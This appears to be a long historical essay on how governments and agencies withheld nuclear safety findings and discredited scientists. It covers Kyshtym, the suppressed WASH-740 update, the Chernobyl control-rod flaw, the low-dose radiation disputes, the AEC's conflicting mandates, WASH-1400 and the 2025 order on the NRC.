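On 29 September 1957, less than two weeks before the Windscale fire, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium complex in the southern Urals. The tank's cooling had failed, the liquid had boiled away, and the dry salts left behind reacted chemically and blew up, spreading radioactive material over a long strip of countryside. Soviet authorities evacuated 10,000 people, according to Davies (2017), in *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. They moved about a thousand in the first ten days and most of the others only after eight months or more. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym because the city that served the plant did not appear on public maps.

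The Soviet government said nothing about the accident for more than thirty years. It could argue that the location and output of a plutonium plant were real military secrets, and that fallout samples could have helped a rival estimate both. This was a reasonable concern in 1957. It weakened in May 1960, when Soviet air defences shot down an American U-2 spy plane whose route included the Urals plants, because the government then knew that the United States was already looking there. The argument never justified keeping the danger from the villagers, who were already living on the contaminated ground and eating what grew on it. With a plain warning, they would have known which food to throw away.

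American intelligence knew that something had happened in the Urals. CIA files released from 1977 onwards contained reports of an accident there, some of them second-hand and conflicting on the details. Opponents of nuclear power concluded that the agency had kept quiet to protect the American industry. That may have been the motive, but intelligence agencies also keep quiet to protect their sources, and the silence is consistent with both. Either way, engineers at Hanford, the American plutonium site, also stored liquid waste in tanks and could have used an account of how the Soviet tank had exploded.

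Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist who had written a history of Lysenko's rule, disclosed the explosion almost by accident. He mentioned it in *New Scientist* in November 1976, apparently assuming that Western experts knew about it. Sir John Hill, the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, called the story "rubbish". Medvedev then went to the library and found papers by Soviet ecologists on fish, plants and birds in areas contaminated with strontium and caesium. Censors had removed the locations and the cause of the contamination, but the species pointed to the Urals. The size of the lakes and the number of large animals killed for samples implied far more contamination than a deliberate experiment would need. Medvedev used this evidence to reconstruct the place and the cause in a book published in 1979, and scientists at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, reached a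 similar conclusion from the same kind of literature.

The Soviet government admitted the Kyshtym accident in 1989. *Chelyabinsk region commemorates the Kyshtym disaster, Chernobyl's secret older brother* (Yefremova, 2008) describes hundreds of victims gathering outside a ministry on the 51st anniversary, still asking officials to recognise them.

### The accident study that was never finished

Some withheld findings concern accidents that have not happened. In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory of the worst accident a large power reactor might suffer. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The numbers were alarming, but they helped the AEC obtain a law it wanted, the Price-Anderson Act, which promised government money to cover accident claims beyond what private insurers would pay.

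The Act was due to expire in 1967. At a hearing in 1964, Congressman Chet Holifield casually asked whether the AEC would update the study before requesting an extension, and a commissioner said yes. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) uses the agency's files to trace what happened next.

Some AEC officials overseeing the update expected a milder result because engineers had learned more about reactors since 1957. But reactors had also grown. The first study had assumed one producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, while the update assumed 1,000. The Brookhaven team defined the worst accident as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false". In their model, the core melted, every safety system failed and a large hole opened in the containment building. An early estimate was 45,000 deaths, but the team later dropped all casualty figures as too uncertain and too inflammatory.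 It estimated $17 billion in damage and significant contamination across 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. The upper figure is nearly the size of Pennsylvania.

Such numbers mean little without a probability, and the AEC tried to get one. It hired the Planning Research Corporation, which used records covering 1,500 reactor-years of operation and was 95 per cent sure that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor per year. A clean record of that length supports a limit of about this size. If the true chance were 1 in 500, the probability of 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be (499/500)<sup>1500</sup>, or about 5 per cent, and if the chance were higher, that probability would be even lower. The firm thought the real risk was below the limit but had too little data to show it. Experts asked for their own judgement suggested a figure as low as 1 in a billion,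 two million times smaller.

If the AEC published the worst case, the coal industry and opponents of particular reactors would use it. If it assumed that the safety systems worked, the estimated damage beyond the plant would be so small that Congress might wonder why the industry needed Price-Anderson. Clifford Beck, who led the update for the AEC, proposed a short summary without numbers, followed some months later by a detailed report. Industry representatives wanted a few bland phrases or nothing. One commissioner, John Palfrey, argued for publication. The AEC was considering reactors in cities at the time, and he said it would be treating the risk as "small enough to impose on large populations" but too big for the companies that built the reactors to bear.

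Palfrey lost, and on 18 June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent Congress a two-page letter that gave no figures. He wrote that a major accident was less likely than before but that the damage could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study. Beck told the officials on his committee that the update had not been completed, which was technically true. Another commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention it. When David Pesonen, who had campaigned against a reactor in California, asked for a copy, Palfrey himself replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

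In the AEC's defense, Walker notes that the update made no great advance in method and confirmed the obvious point that a bigger reactor can do more damage if everything fails, so engineers lost nothing vital. He also accepts that critics would have used the worst case to frighten people, and a figure like 45,000 deaths does mislead when nobody can estimate its likelihood. But Congress was deciding on an insurance law, and the size of the possible loss is basic to any decision about insurance. City residents had a similar interest in knowing it. The AEC could have given them the figures together with Beck's draft on why such an accident was unlikely.

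The AEC's recorded reasons for withholding the findings were the coal lobby, public acceptance and the growth of the industry, which it had a legal duty to promote as well as to regulate. No military secret was at stake. Walker also observes that the agency became less forthright as its hopes of a favourable result faded. This doesn't prove that it would have published good news, but it is about as strong as archival evidence usually gets. The AEC released the draft papers in 1973, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act.

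### The control rods at Chernobyl

The Soviet Union withheld safety findings even from reactor operators, whereas at Windscale and Brookhaven they were withheld mostly from people outside the plant.

The RBMK was a Soviet power reactor with a graphite core, cooled by water flowing past the fuel. Graphite slows neutrons down, which keeps the chain reaction going. Water absorbs some of them, which holds the reaction back slightly. To reduce power or shut the reactor down, operators lowered rods of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly.

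About 4.5 metres of graphite hung below each boron section. When operators raised the rod, the graphite kept the channel from filling with water, which weakly absorbs neutrons. But the core was 7 metres high, so when a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with more than a metre of water beneath it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out that water before any boron arrived. For a few seconds, the bottom of the core absorbed fewer neutrons, and the chain reaction there sped up.

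This hardly mattered when most rods were already partly inserted. But when nearly all of them were fully raised and the reaction was concentrated near the bottom, pressing the shutdown button could briefly speed up the reaction. A second weakness made this worse. Extra heat turned cooling water into steam, which absorbs far fewer neutrons, so the power rose further and produced more steam.

Soviet engineers had warnings of both problems. In November 1975 a fuel channel burst at the first unit of the Leningrad plant while operators were raising its power with few control rods in the core. The accident showed how hard the reactor was to control in that state. Leningrad belonged to the secretive ministry that built the country's nuclear weapons, and little of what the investigators learned reached the electricity ministry, which oversaw Chernobyl. In 1983 physicists starting up a new RBMK at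 Ignalina, in Lithuania, measured the rod effect directly.

The reactor's designers wrote to the other plants about the Ignalina finding and promised changes. The changes were not made, and the precautions the designers recommended were not added to the operating instructions. Many specialists seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. The case involved both withholding and a failure to act on a finding that several institutions already had.

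Those conditions arose at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The operators were preparing an electrical test when the power fell almost to zero. They withdrew nearly all the rods to raise it to about 6 per cent of the maximum. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but only the equivalent of about eight remained. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds.

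In August 1986 Soviet delegates gave their account of the Chernobyl accident at a meeting in Vienna. An expert group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied on it for its first report, INSAG-1, which mainly blamed operators for breaking the rules. The next year a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years each. After Soviet investigators reopened the case, the group revised its view in INSAG-7 (1992). It gave more weight to the reactor's design, above all the control rods, and to a system in which safety knowledge did not reach the people who needed it. It also withdrew some charges, including one that the operators had broken a rule against running the reactor for long at such low power, because no such rule existed at the time. The group still criticised the operators for continuing a test in conditions nobody had planned for.

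The Chernobyl operators knew the rule requiring a minimum number of control rods in the core as a way to keep power evenly spread. Nobody had taught them that with too few rods in the core, the emergency shutdown could itself cause a power surge. People break rules whose purpose seems minor, and operators who knew of this danger would have had a strong reason to stop much earlier. This weakens the usual defence of the designers, which is that a warning would have made no difference because the operators broke the rule. A government could explain keeping the flaw out of *Pravda* by arguing that publicity would have forced it to close reactors its cities relied on, but that argument does not justify withholding the information from the operators.

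### After the explosion

Soviet authorities then kept the accident's effects secret as well. That summer, doctors in Ukraine examined 70,000 children and more than 100,000 adults, according to a historian's essay, AAUP's *The Big Secret in the Academy Is That Most Research Is Secret*. The doctors had no access to the classified measurements of radioactivity in soil and food, so they estimated doses from their patients' blood and thyroids. All Chernobyl health data stayed restricted until June 1989.

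Two months before that, Evgenii Konoplia, the head of a Belarusian research institute, sent Moscow a 25-page report. His teams had found that people were getting most of their radiation from food, including in a region with much less fallout. Families could have acted on this finding. He also reported rises in heart and lung disease. These are harder to assess because, as he acknowledged, doctors who examine more people find more illness.

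The evidence of thyroid cancer was clearer. Soviet doctors gave biopsies from children to an international team that the IAEA had organised at Moscow's request. The team's health lead, the American physician Fred Mettler, told a meeting in 1991 that the samples had "checked out", but according to the essay the team's final report mentioned only "rumors" of such cancers. Specialists now attribute thousands of them to Chernobyl, mainly because children drank contaminated milk in the first weeks. Milk from the area around Windscale had been poured away within days of the accident there, even though Macmillan withheld Penney's report.

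## Discrediting the scientist: the dispute over low-dose radiation

Once a government scientist has announced a finding at a conference, the government can no longer withhold it, but it can still discredit the scientist. Discrediting means attacking a scientist's standing, funding or post because of a finding, instead of responding to it with evidence or argument.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell an attempt to discredit a scientist from ordinary criticism, because scientists often call each other's work incompetent, laboratories close groups that produce little, and an alarming claim about cancer deserves close scrutiny. One sign is whether officials respond to the data and method or only to the scientist's credentials and motives. Another is timing, since an agency that takes away a scientist's staff before any independent review could not have been acting on that review. The best evidence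 is how the agency treated equally weak work that suited it.

An agency can do well on one of these points and badly on the others. In 1969 and 1970 the AEC gave two of its scientists a serious scientific answer, but they were also punished.

### Referees for half a paper

In 1963 the AEC set up a biomedical programme at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, to study how fallout and other radiation affect people. John Gofman, a chemist and physician, headed the programme. He had earned his doctorate under Seaborg, who was by then the AEC's chairman. Arthur Tamplin, a biophysicist, led a group under Gofman.

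In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed in magazines and on television that fallout from weapons tests had killed 375,000 American infants. Tamplin concluded that Sternglass had overstated the effect at least a hundredfold, but his own estimates were still as high as 4,000 infant deaths and 8,000 fetal deaths. As Walker recounts, John Totter, head of the AEC's Division of Biology and Medicine, approved of the criticism of Sternglass but objected to Tamplin's estimates. He suggested that Tamplin publish the criticism in *Environment*, a magazine for general readers, and send the estimates to a refereed technical journal.

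Totter had scientific grounds for doubting the estimates, since he thought experiments on mice and dogs contradicted them. But both halves of the paper came from the same analysis, and he wanted only the unwelcome half refereed. Tamplin refused. The AEC did not stop him, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published his article with the estimates that December.

### From 0.17 rem to 32,000 cancers

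By then the two men had turned to nuclear power stations. Federal guidance allowed the population an average of 0.17 rem a year from man-made sources other than medicine. A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm, and natural background radiation gives most people between 0.05 and 0.2 rem a year. *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* (Calabrese, 2023) traces the limit to a 1956 panel of geneticists who were worried about inherited damage and did not estimate cancer risk. The panel proposed that nobody receive more than 10 rem of man-made radiation in a 30-year generation. Medicine already accounted for about half of that, leaving 5 rem, or 0.17 rem a year.

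Gofman and Tamplin presented an estimate of the cancer risk from low-dose radiation to a meeting of engineers in San Francisco on 29 October 1969. The human evidence came from doses of around 100 rem and above. To estimate the harm from smaller doses, they assumed that harm is proportional to dose and that no dose is entirely safe, which is known as the linear no-threshold model. They also assumed that 100 rem doubles a person's risk of cancer, so that each rem raises the risk by 1 per cent.

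Thirty years at 0.17 rem a year comes to about 5 rem, which would raise the cancer rate by 5 per cent. Each year about 280 in every 100,000 Americans developed cancer, so a 5 per cent increase meant 14 more cases per 100,000, or 14,000 a year among the roughly 100 million people over thirty. They added 2,000 because young children are more sensitive, for a total of 16,000. (Walker gives the figure they announced as 17,000.) Soon afterwards they decided that 50 rem was enough to double the risk, an increase of 2 per cent per rem, which doubled the total to 32,000. About 320,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so at that rate 5 rem would also add a tenth to cancer deaths, or about 32,000 a year.

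### The scientific reply

The AEC's staff answered the calculation by pointing out that the limits applied at the boundary of a nuclear plant, so the whole country could not receive doses close to them. They objected to extrapolating from high doses, because there were strong signs that radiation spread over years does less harm than the same dose delivered at once. They added that other experts had found a much smaller risk in the same data. Commissioner Theos Thompson estimated that all the nuclear plants running, under construction or planned would cause less than one extra case of cancer a year.

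Scientists with no stake in the AEC also thought the estimates were too high. Calabrese quotes the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who called them "highly implausible", and Marvin Schneiderman, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, who thought they were ten times too high even on the pair's own assumptions.

Gofman and Tamplin had conceded in San Francisco that nobody was receiving anywhere near 0.17 rem from nuclear power. Their number described what the guidance would permit, which is a fair thing to ask about a safety limit, but they often spoke as if it were a forecast. Tamplin also wrongly said that the existing rules assumed a safe threshold and ignored the way some radioactive substances build up in the food chain.

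### What happened to Tamplin's group

The AEC's commissioners considered requiring the two men to clear their public statements in advance but decided against it. Seaborg argued strongly that other scientists should answer them. Managers at Livermore, which the University of California ran under contract, were less restrained. After Gofman testified to a Senate subcommittee in November 1969, they told him to get approval for future talks and papers, according to Calabrese. In December Roger Batzel, an associate director, pressed Tamplin to rewrite a conference paper that called for a halt to building nuclear plants. The pair later complained that Batzel had left little in it "but the prepositions and conjunctions". Walker thinks they exaggerated, because the talk Tamplin gave was still forceful, but he calls the censorship indefensible.

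By July 1970, eleven of Tamplin's twelve staff had gone to other projects. Batzel said that the laboratory's budget had shrunk, that seven of the eleven had moved by mutual agreement, and that the work of three others no longer merited support. The AEC added that the loss hardly affected the pair's work on radiation limits, which relied on published studies. Budgets had fallen across the national laboratories, but Walker, who wrote as historian for the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, concluded that the cut was retaliation. The cut fell far more heavily on Tamplin than on others, and the AEC barely tried to explain why his work had suddenly lost its value. Walker could not establish who made the decision.

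Bad manners do not explain it either, since Gofman was much the ruder of the two. He told a lunch audience in March 1970 that there was "not a shred of honesty" in any AEC official, and Livermore's director eventually told him to stop writing libellous letters or leave. An employer can reasonably object to such behaviour, yet Gofman lost only two of his twelve staff, and he did not consider that a reprisal.

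The demand for lower limits was not the offence either. When the AEC's staff consulted Lederberg in early 1971, he proposed holding every member of the public below 0.01 rem a year, one-fiftieth of the existing limit for an individual. Seaborg welcomed the idea, although it was stricter than the tenfold cut Gofman and Tamplin had at first asked for. But Lederberg was a Nobel laureate at Stanford giving advice the AEC had requested, while Gofman and Tamplin were AEC-funded scientists publicly accusing it of endangering lives.

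The timing also counts against the laboratory. In January 1970 Robert Finch, the health secretary, said the questions the pair raised justified a fresh look at the evidence, and the government commissioned the National Academy of Sciences to carry out a review, which was expected to take two years. Tamplin lost his group within six months. Both men eventually left Livermore, and Gofman returned to Berkeley.

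### Lower limits and a lower estimate

The AEC's own regulatory staff had wanted tighter limits before the dispute became public, and for a while they proposed deeper cuts than Gofman and Tamplin did. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, blocked them in early 1970. In June 1971 the AEC went ahead over the committee's objections. It proposed that reactor designers aim to keep the dose at a plant's boundary to about 0.005 rem a year, a hundredth of the limit for an individual, but left the existing limit in place.

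Harold Price, the AEC's head of regulation, denied that this was a response to the two scientists. Walker doubts that the AEC would have defied the committee and much of the industry without the pressure the scientists had created. He notes that most operating plants already met the new figures. This supports the AEC's claim that real exposures were tiny, but also means that the AEC could have lowered the limit earlier at little cost.

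In 1972 the National Academy of Sciences published its review, known as BEIR I after the committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiations that wrote it. For the same case, 5 rem per person over thirty years, the committee estimated 3,000 to 15,000 extra cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000. The AEC's critics had exaggerated the risk. The most likely figure was less than a fifth of their 32,000, although the top of the range nearly reached their first figure. The committee also judged the 0.17 rem guide, which the AEC had been defending, unnecessarily high because the country could meet its needs with far lower exposures.

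Calabrese, a toxicologist and long-standing opponent of the linear model, thinks the scandal was how much influence Gofman and Tamplin had. He argues that they had almost no background in cancer risk, wrote fourteen papers in about three weeks to overwhelm their opponents at a congressional hearing, and adjusted their assumptions to arrive at 32,000. BEIR I endorsed the linear model for cancer, and the Environmental Protection Agency later extended it to chemicals, which Calabrese regards as a political victory the two could not have won through peer review. His criticism of their haste is convincing, but it does not show that the Academy's committee was wrong. His objections to the linear model, which is again in dispute among American regulators, do not depend on Gofman and Tamplin's involvement.

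Calabrese also says that expert bodies a decade later put the risk about ten times lower than Gofman and Tamplin had. More recent estimates narrow the gap. INWORKS, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, reported in 2023 that death rates from solid cancers rose by roughly half a per cent per rem. Using that rate in Gofman and Tamplin's calculation gives about 8,000 deaths a year. Radiation agencies commonly assume one fatal cancer for every 2,000 person-rem, meaning 2,000 people receiving one rem each, or any equivalent combination. At 0.17 rem each, the 205 million Americans of 1970 would have received 35 million person-rem a year, enough to cause about 17,000 eventual deaths. This result is higher partly because it counts doses received after the age of thirty. So 32,000 was probably two to four times too high for an exposure that never happened,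 and the Academy's preferred figure was somewhat low. These estimates still assume that risk stays proportional to dose, even at doses whose effects are too small to measure directly.

### The Hanford workers

In 1964 the AEC hired Thomas Mancuso, an occupational health researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, to find out whether low doses of radiation were harming workers at its plants. The largest dataset came from the Hanford plutonium site in Washington State, where workers had worn radiation badges since the 1940s. Mancuso traced deaths through claims for Social Security benefits and took the causes from death certificates.

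He published the Hanford results in 1977 with two British colleagues, Alice Stewart and George Kneale. Blum, Johnson and Mulvihill (1979), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Mancuso, Stewart, and Kneale Report*, reprint the paper. It covers 3,520 men who died between 1944 and 1972, 670 of them from cancer. The men who died of cancer had received 1.38 rad on average, and the others 0.99. (For this kind of radiation a rad is about the same as a rem.)

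If every rad adds the same amount of risk, men who die of cancer will tend to have higher doses than the rest, and the gap shows how strong the effect is. If *R* is the average dose among all the dead, *S* the average of the squared doses, and *D* the dose that doubles the risk, the average dose among the cancer deaths should be (*R* + *S*/*D*) / (1 + *R*/*D*). Mancuso's team solved for *D* using doses up to twelve years before death, where the gap was widest, and got 12.2 rads. A worker at the legal limit of 5 rem a year would have reached that in under three years. The team attributed 6 or 7 per cent of the cancers among exposed men to radiation.

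Mancuso had lost his contract by then. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's plants, said he was not producing publishable results. Mancuso said officials were punishing him for earlier refusing to release his preliminary results. They had wanted to use those results to rebut Samuel Milham, a Washington State researcher who had found excess cancers among Hanford workers in 1974.

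A House health subcommittee held a hearing in February 1978, and Congress's auditors at the GAO followed with *Review of the Department of Energy's Controversial Termination of a Research Contract* (1979). The auditors found that officials had long been unhappy with Mancuso and had seriously considered replacing him years before anyone knew of Milham's findings. They criticised the department for not acting sooner. This is evidence against Mancuso's version. But according to *The Health Effects of Low-Dose Radiation on Atomic Workers*, which draws on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, officials had thought the study's design inadequate from the start, paid for it anyway because they wanted to prove to workers that their exposures were safe, and took it away from Mancuso when it seemed likely to show more cancer. The two accounts are compatible, since officials may have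 doubted the study all along but tolerated its faults while they expected reassuring results.

The department then gave the study to its other contractors. GAO thought these were not necessarily bad choices but saw an "image problem" in having the contractors who developed nuclear power also study its safety. The problem went beyond image, because workers could not know whether to believe those contractors if they found no extra cancer. A department worried only about Mancuso's competence could have chosen another university.

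Blum and colleagues, at the Mount Sinai School of Medicine in New York, answered Mancuso fairly, by examining the paper and re-analysing the data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by then a separate agency, paid for the work. They objected that the study compared dead men only with other dead men, leaving out workers who were still alive, and that it took no account of smoking. A few very large doses raised the averages, and raised *S* even more because it squares the doses. They found no convincing link between radiation and cancer in the data and called for a better study. They also admitted that they might have been too harsh because the paper was so hard to follow.

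The INWORKS study, which includes Hanford workers, has since found that low doses do raise the risk of cancer, as Mancuso claimed, but by about a sixteenth of what his doubling dose implies. At that rate, radiation would have caused only about five of the 442 cancer deaths among his exposed men, far too few for his method to detect.

Tamplin should have kept his group until the Academy had reported, and the Hanford data should have gone to someone independent, even though both men's numbers were too high. Their treatment does not make those numbers more believable. Officials punish scientists for findings that embarrass them, and an estimate of 32,000 deaths a year is more embarrassing than one of 6,000, so they may be more likely to punish a scientist who exaggerates a danger than one who gets it right.

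## One agency that promotes a technology and judges its safety

The AEC paid both Tamplin and Mancuso to look for harm from an industry that it also had a legal duty to build up. Such an agency has a double mandate to promote a technology and judge its safety. Ordinary management in such an agency can produce a reassuring finding without anyone ordering it.

The agency funds both duties from the same budget. A new reactor gives a director something to show Congress, whereas a successful safety test shows only that nothing needs to change. People who get reactors built win promotion, and some of them then decide what the safety staff will study. They are likely to prefer tests that help finish a design to tests that could only count against it. The burden of proof also matters when evidence is thin. If nobody has tried an emergency system at full size, the agency can refuse a licence until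 someone shows that the system works, or grant one unless someone shows that it fails. Whether the plant opens then depends on which rule the agency uses, even if everyone reads the test results correctly.

A double mandate can look from outside like regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of a separate regulator. The industry might hire the regulator's staff, supply most of its information, or persuade friendly legislators to restrict its budget. Splitting an agency in two ends a double mandate but does nothing to prevent capture. It could even make capture easier, since a small regulator that deals with a single industry has few other allies.

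### The AEC's three jobs

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made bombs and the government owned everything to do with atomic energy. The 1954 Act let private companies build reactors and told the AEC both to encourage them and to regulate them. This was reasonable at the time because few people outside the AEC and its contractors understood reactors. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) describes regulation as one of the agency's three main functions, alongside weapons and the promotion of civilian uses. Walker writes that the other two received most of the agency's attention and resources, and he calls the arrangement a "statutory conflict of interest".

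In 1971 Seaborg, the AEC chairman, whose agency licensed reactors, and a technical writer promised in a book that nuclear power would "soon be so cheap and so abundant" that it would transform poor countries. The AEC did partly separate regulation from promotion. From 1961 its regulatory staff reported directly to the commissioners instead of the general manager, who ran the rest of the agency. But the division that developed reactors still ran safety research, so the regulators depended on their promotional colleagues for evidence.

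The engineers who knew most about reactor accidents were not independent either, because they worked for organisations that depended on AEC contracts. In 1969 the AEC employed about 7,200 people directly, while its contractors, which ran the national laboratories, employed about 125,000. The Joint Committee, the AEC's only overseer in Congress, wanted nuclear power to grow.

### The emergency cooling hearings

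A reactor that has just shut down still produces about 7 per cent of its full heat, because its fission products keep decaying. If a large pipe breaks, the cooling water escapes as steam, and emergency systems must quickly get fresh water to the fuel. In 1967 an AEC task force warned that a melted core in one of the large new plants might break through the containment building, which made emergency cooling the main defence against a disaster.

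Nobody had tested emergency cooling at full scale. A test reactor in Idaho that could have provided much of the evidence on whether it worked was years behind schedule. Milton Shaw, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission's reactor development division, gave priority to the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, and safety work on the ordinary reactors that utilities were buying was underfunded. In late 1970, engineers in Idaho simulated a pipe break in a small, electrically heated model. Most of the emergency water flowed out of the break without reaching the core. The model was too crude to show that a real plant would behave the same way, but the commission's computer programs had not predicted the result.

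In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria and kept licensing plants. The main criterion required the metal around the fuel to stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) in a calculated accident. Opponents of several plants challenged the criteria, so in January 1972 the AEC opened a single national hearing. It ran for 125 days over the next year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages. About sixty citizens' groups took part, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had founded in 1969.

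The most damaging testimony came from the AEC's own laboratories. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge testified that hot fuel rods could swell and block the flow of water, a danger he thought the criteria did not adequately cover. He named more than two dozen specialists who shared his reservations. Engineers from Idaho doubted the computer programs. It also emerged that two members of the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned their superiors before the interim criteria came out that nobody understood the systems well enough to license plants that relied on them.

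In December 1973 the AEC lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and restricted how much of the metal could oxidise. Shaw had left by then, after a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from his division. In December 1978 the Idaho reactor ran its first such test with nuclear fuel, and the emergency water cooled the core better than the licensing calculations had predicted. The AEC had been right about the equipment, though it had lacked the evidence at the time, as the dissenters said. An agency responsible only for safety would have had no reason to give a breeder reactor priority over that test.

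Congress divided the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and regulation in January 1975 and had its own research office. Weapons, laboratories and reactor development went to a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Congress made the split partly because of the conflict of interest and partly because the 1973 oil embargo made politicians want a single agency to develop every kind of energy.

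### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC inherited a large unfinished study from the AEC. In 1972 the AEC had asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely serious accidents were. The AEC had been unable to estimate this when it updated WASH-740. An AEC official led the study's staff. The NRC published the study in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, known as WASH-1400.

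Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the faults that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of several rare faults if any one of them would be enough to cause the failure, and multiplies them if all must happen together.

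Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of a reactor's operation, and either of two emergency pumps can then cool the core. A pump is useless if its motor fails (8 times in 1,000) or its valve sticks (2 in 1,000), so each pump fails about 1 time in 100. The fault tree gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for losing both. The event tree multiplies this by the yearly chance of a pipe break, 0.001, which gives one melted core in 10 million reactor-years. If the containment fails in one melt out of ten, a large release happens once in 100 million reactor-years.

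The multiplication is valid only if the two pumps fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a flood in the room they share or a fitter who sets both valves wrongly. The probability of such a failure is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Adding the chance that both fail separately, 0.009 × 0.009, gives about 0.0011, which is eleven times the first answer. A third pump would make system failure a hundred times less likely if the pumps were independent, but would barely reduce the risk if the same cause could disable all three.

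In March 1975, while the team was finishing its work, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. That single fire damaged about 1,600 cables and knocked out all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. It nearly led to disaster, but the operators kept the core covered by using other pumps.

The team knew about the problem. When it couldn't estimate a shared cause directly, it took the geometric mean of the probabilities under full independence (0.0001 in the example) and full dependence (0.01), which is 0.001. Reviewers later objected that this method was arbitrary.

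The study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and concluded that most melts would kill few people or none. The executive summary gave an American's yearly chance of dying as 1 in 4,000 from a car accident, 1 in 2 million from lightning and 1 in 5 billion from an accident at any of 100 nuclear plants. It also described the plants as about as likely as a meteorite to kill a thousand people at once. But these comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident. For the worst case it considered, the team estimated 3,300 such deaths and roughly 45,000 fatal cancers, at 1,500 a year over about thirty years.

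In 1977, under pressure from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed a review group led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California. The group reported in September 1978 that the method was an advance and that regulators should use it more. It could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. It also found that the executive summary described the report badly and had lent itself to misuse. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

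Ten weeks later, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes caused about half the core to melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had ranked small leaks and human error as bigger dangers than the large pipe breaks that had dominated the cooling hearings. The NRC later used the study's methods widely, as did engineers in spaceflight and the chemical industry.

Separating regulation from promotion did not prevent the misleading summary, which came out under the name of the new regulator, the NRC. But the NRC appointed critics and disowned the summary after just over three years, whereas the AEC had kept its update of WASH-740 secret for eight years.

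### A separate regulator under presidential orders

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission". The order set a national policy of expanding nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. According to the NRC (2026), proposed rules were due by 23 February 2026 and final rules by 23 November 2026.

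Three weeks after signing the order, Trump removed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman whose term had four years left. The 1974 Act allowed removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House alleged none of these, and the administration held that presidents may remove such officials at will. The remaining commissioners could see that their own terms offered little protection, though there is no evidence that Hanson was removed over a safety finding.

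The White House also gained a say in the NRC's rules. Its regulatory office reviews them before public comment and again before they become final, taking 70 days on average, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a think tank that supports advanced reactors.

Congress gave promotion and safety to separate agencies, but one president appoints the heads of both. The NRC still has no reactors to promote, so it does not have a double mandate in the old sense. The president's order is not regulatory capture either, although the industry may benefit from it. An elected president is entitled to want more nuclear power, and Congress itself told the NRC in 2024 to regulate more efficiently. But the order also took a position on a scientific question, which went beyond policy.

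### The straight line and the reasonable effort

Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which Gofman and Tamplin used, even the smallest dose adds a proportional risk of cancer. The public limit in the United States is 0.1 rem a year above background. Over seventy years that comes to 7 rem, and at one fatal cancer per 2,000 person-rem it adds 7/2,000, or 0.35 percentage points, to a person's risk. The NRC's own estimate is the same, an increase from 20 to 20.35 per cent, as Pappas (2026) reports in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*

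If every dose carries some risk, even small doses are worth avoiding when this is cheap. American rules have therefore required operators to stay under the limits and to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Operators can weigh the cost when deciding what is reasonable. The NRC has used a benchmark of $5,200 per person-rem, or about $10 million for each death prevented. If there were a safe threshold, money spent on reducing doses below it would prevent no harm.

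In the order, Trump said that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis". He told the NRC to reconsider both and consider fixed, "determinate" limits instead (Zhang 2026, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*).

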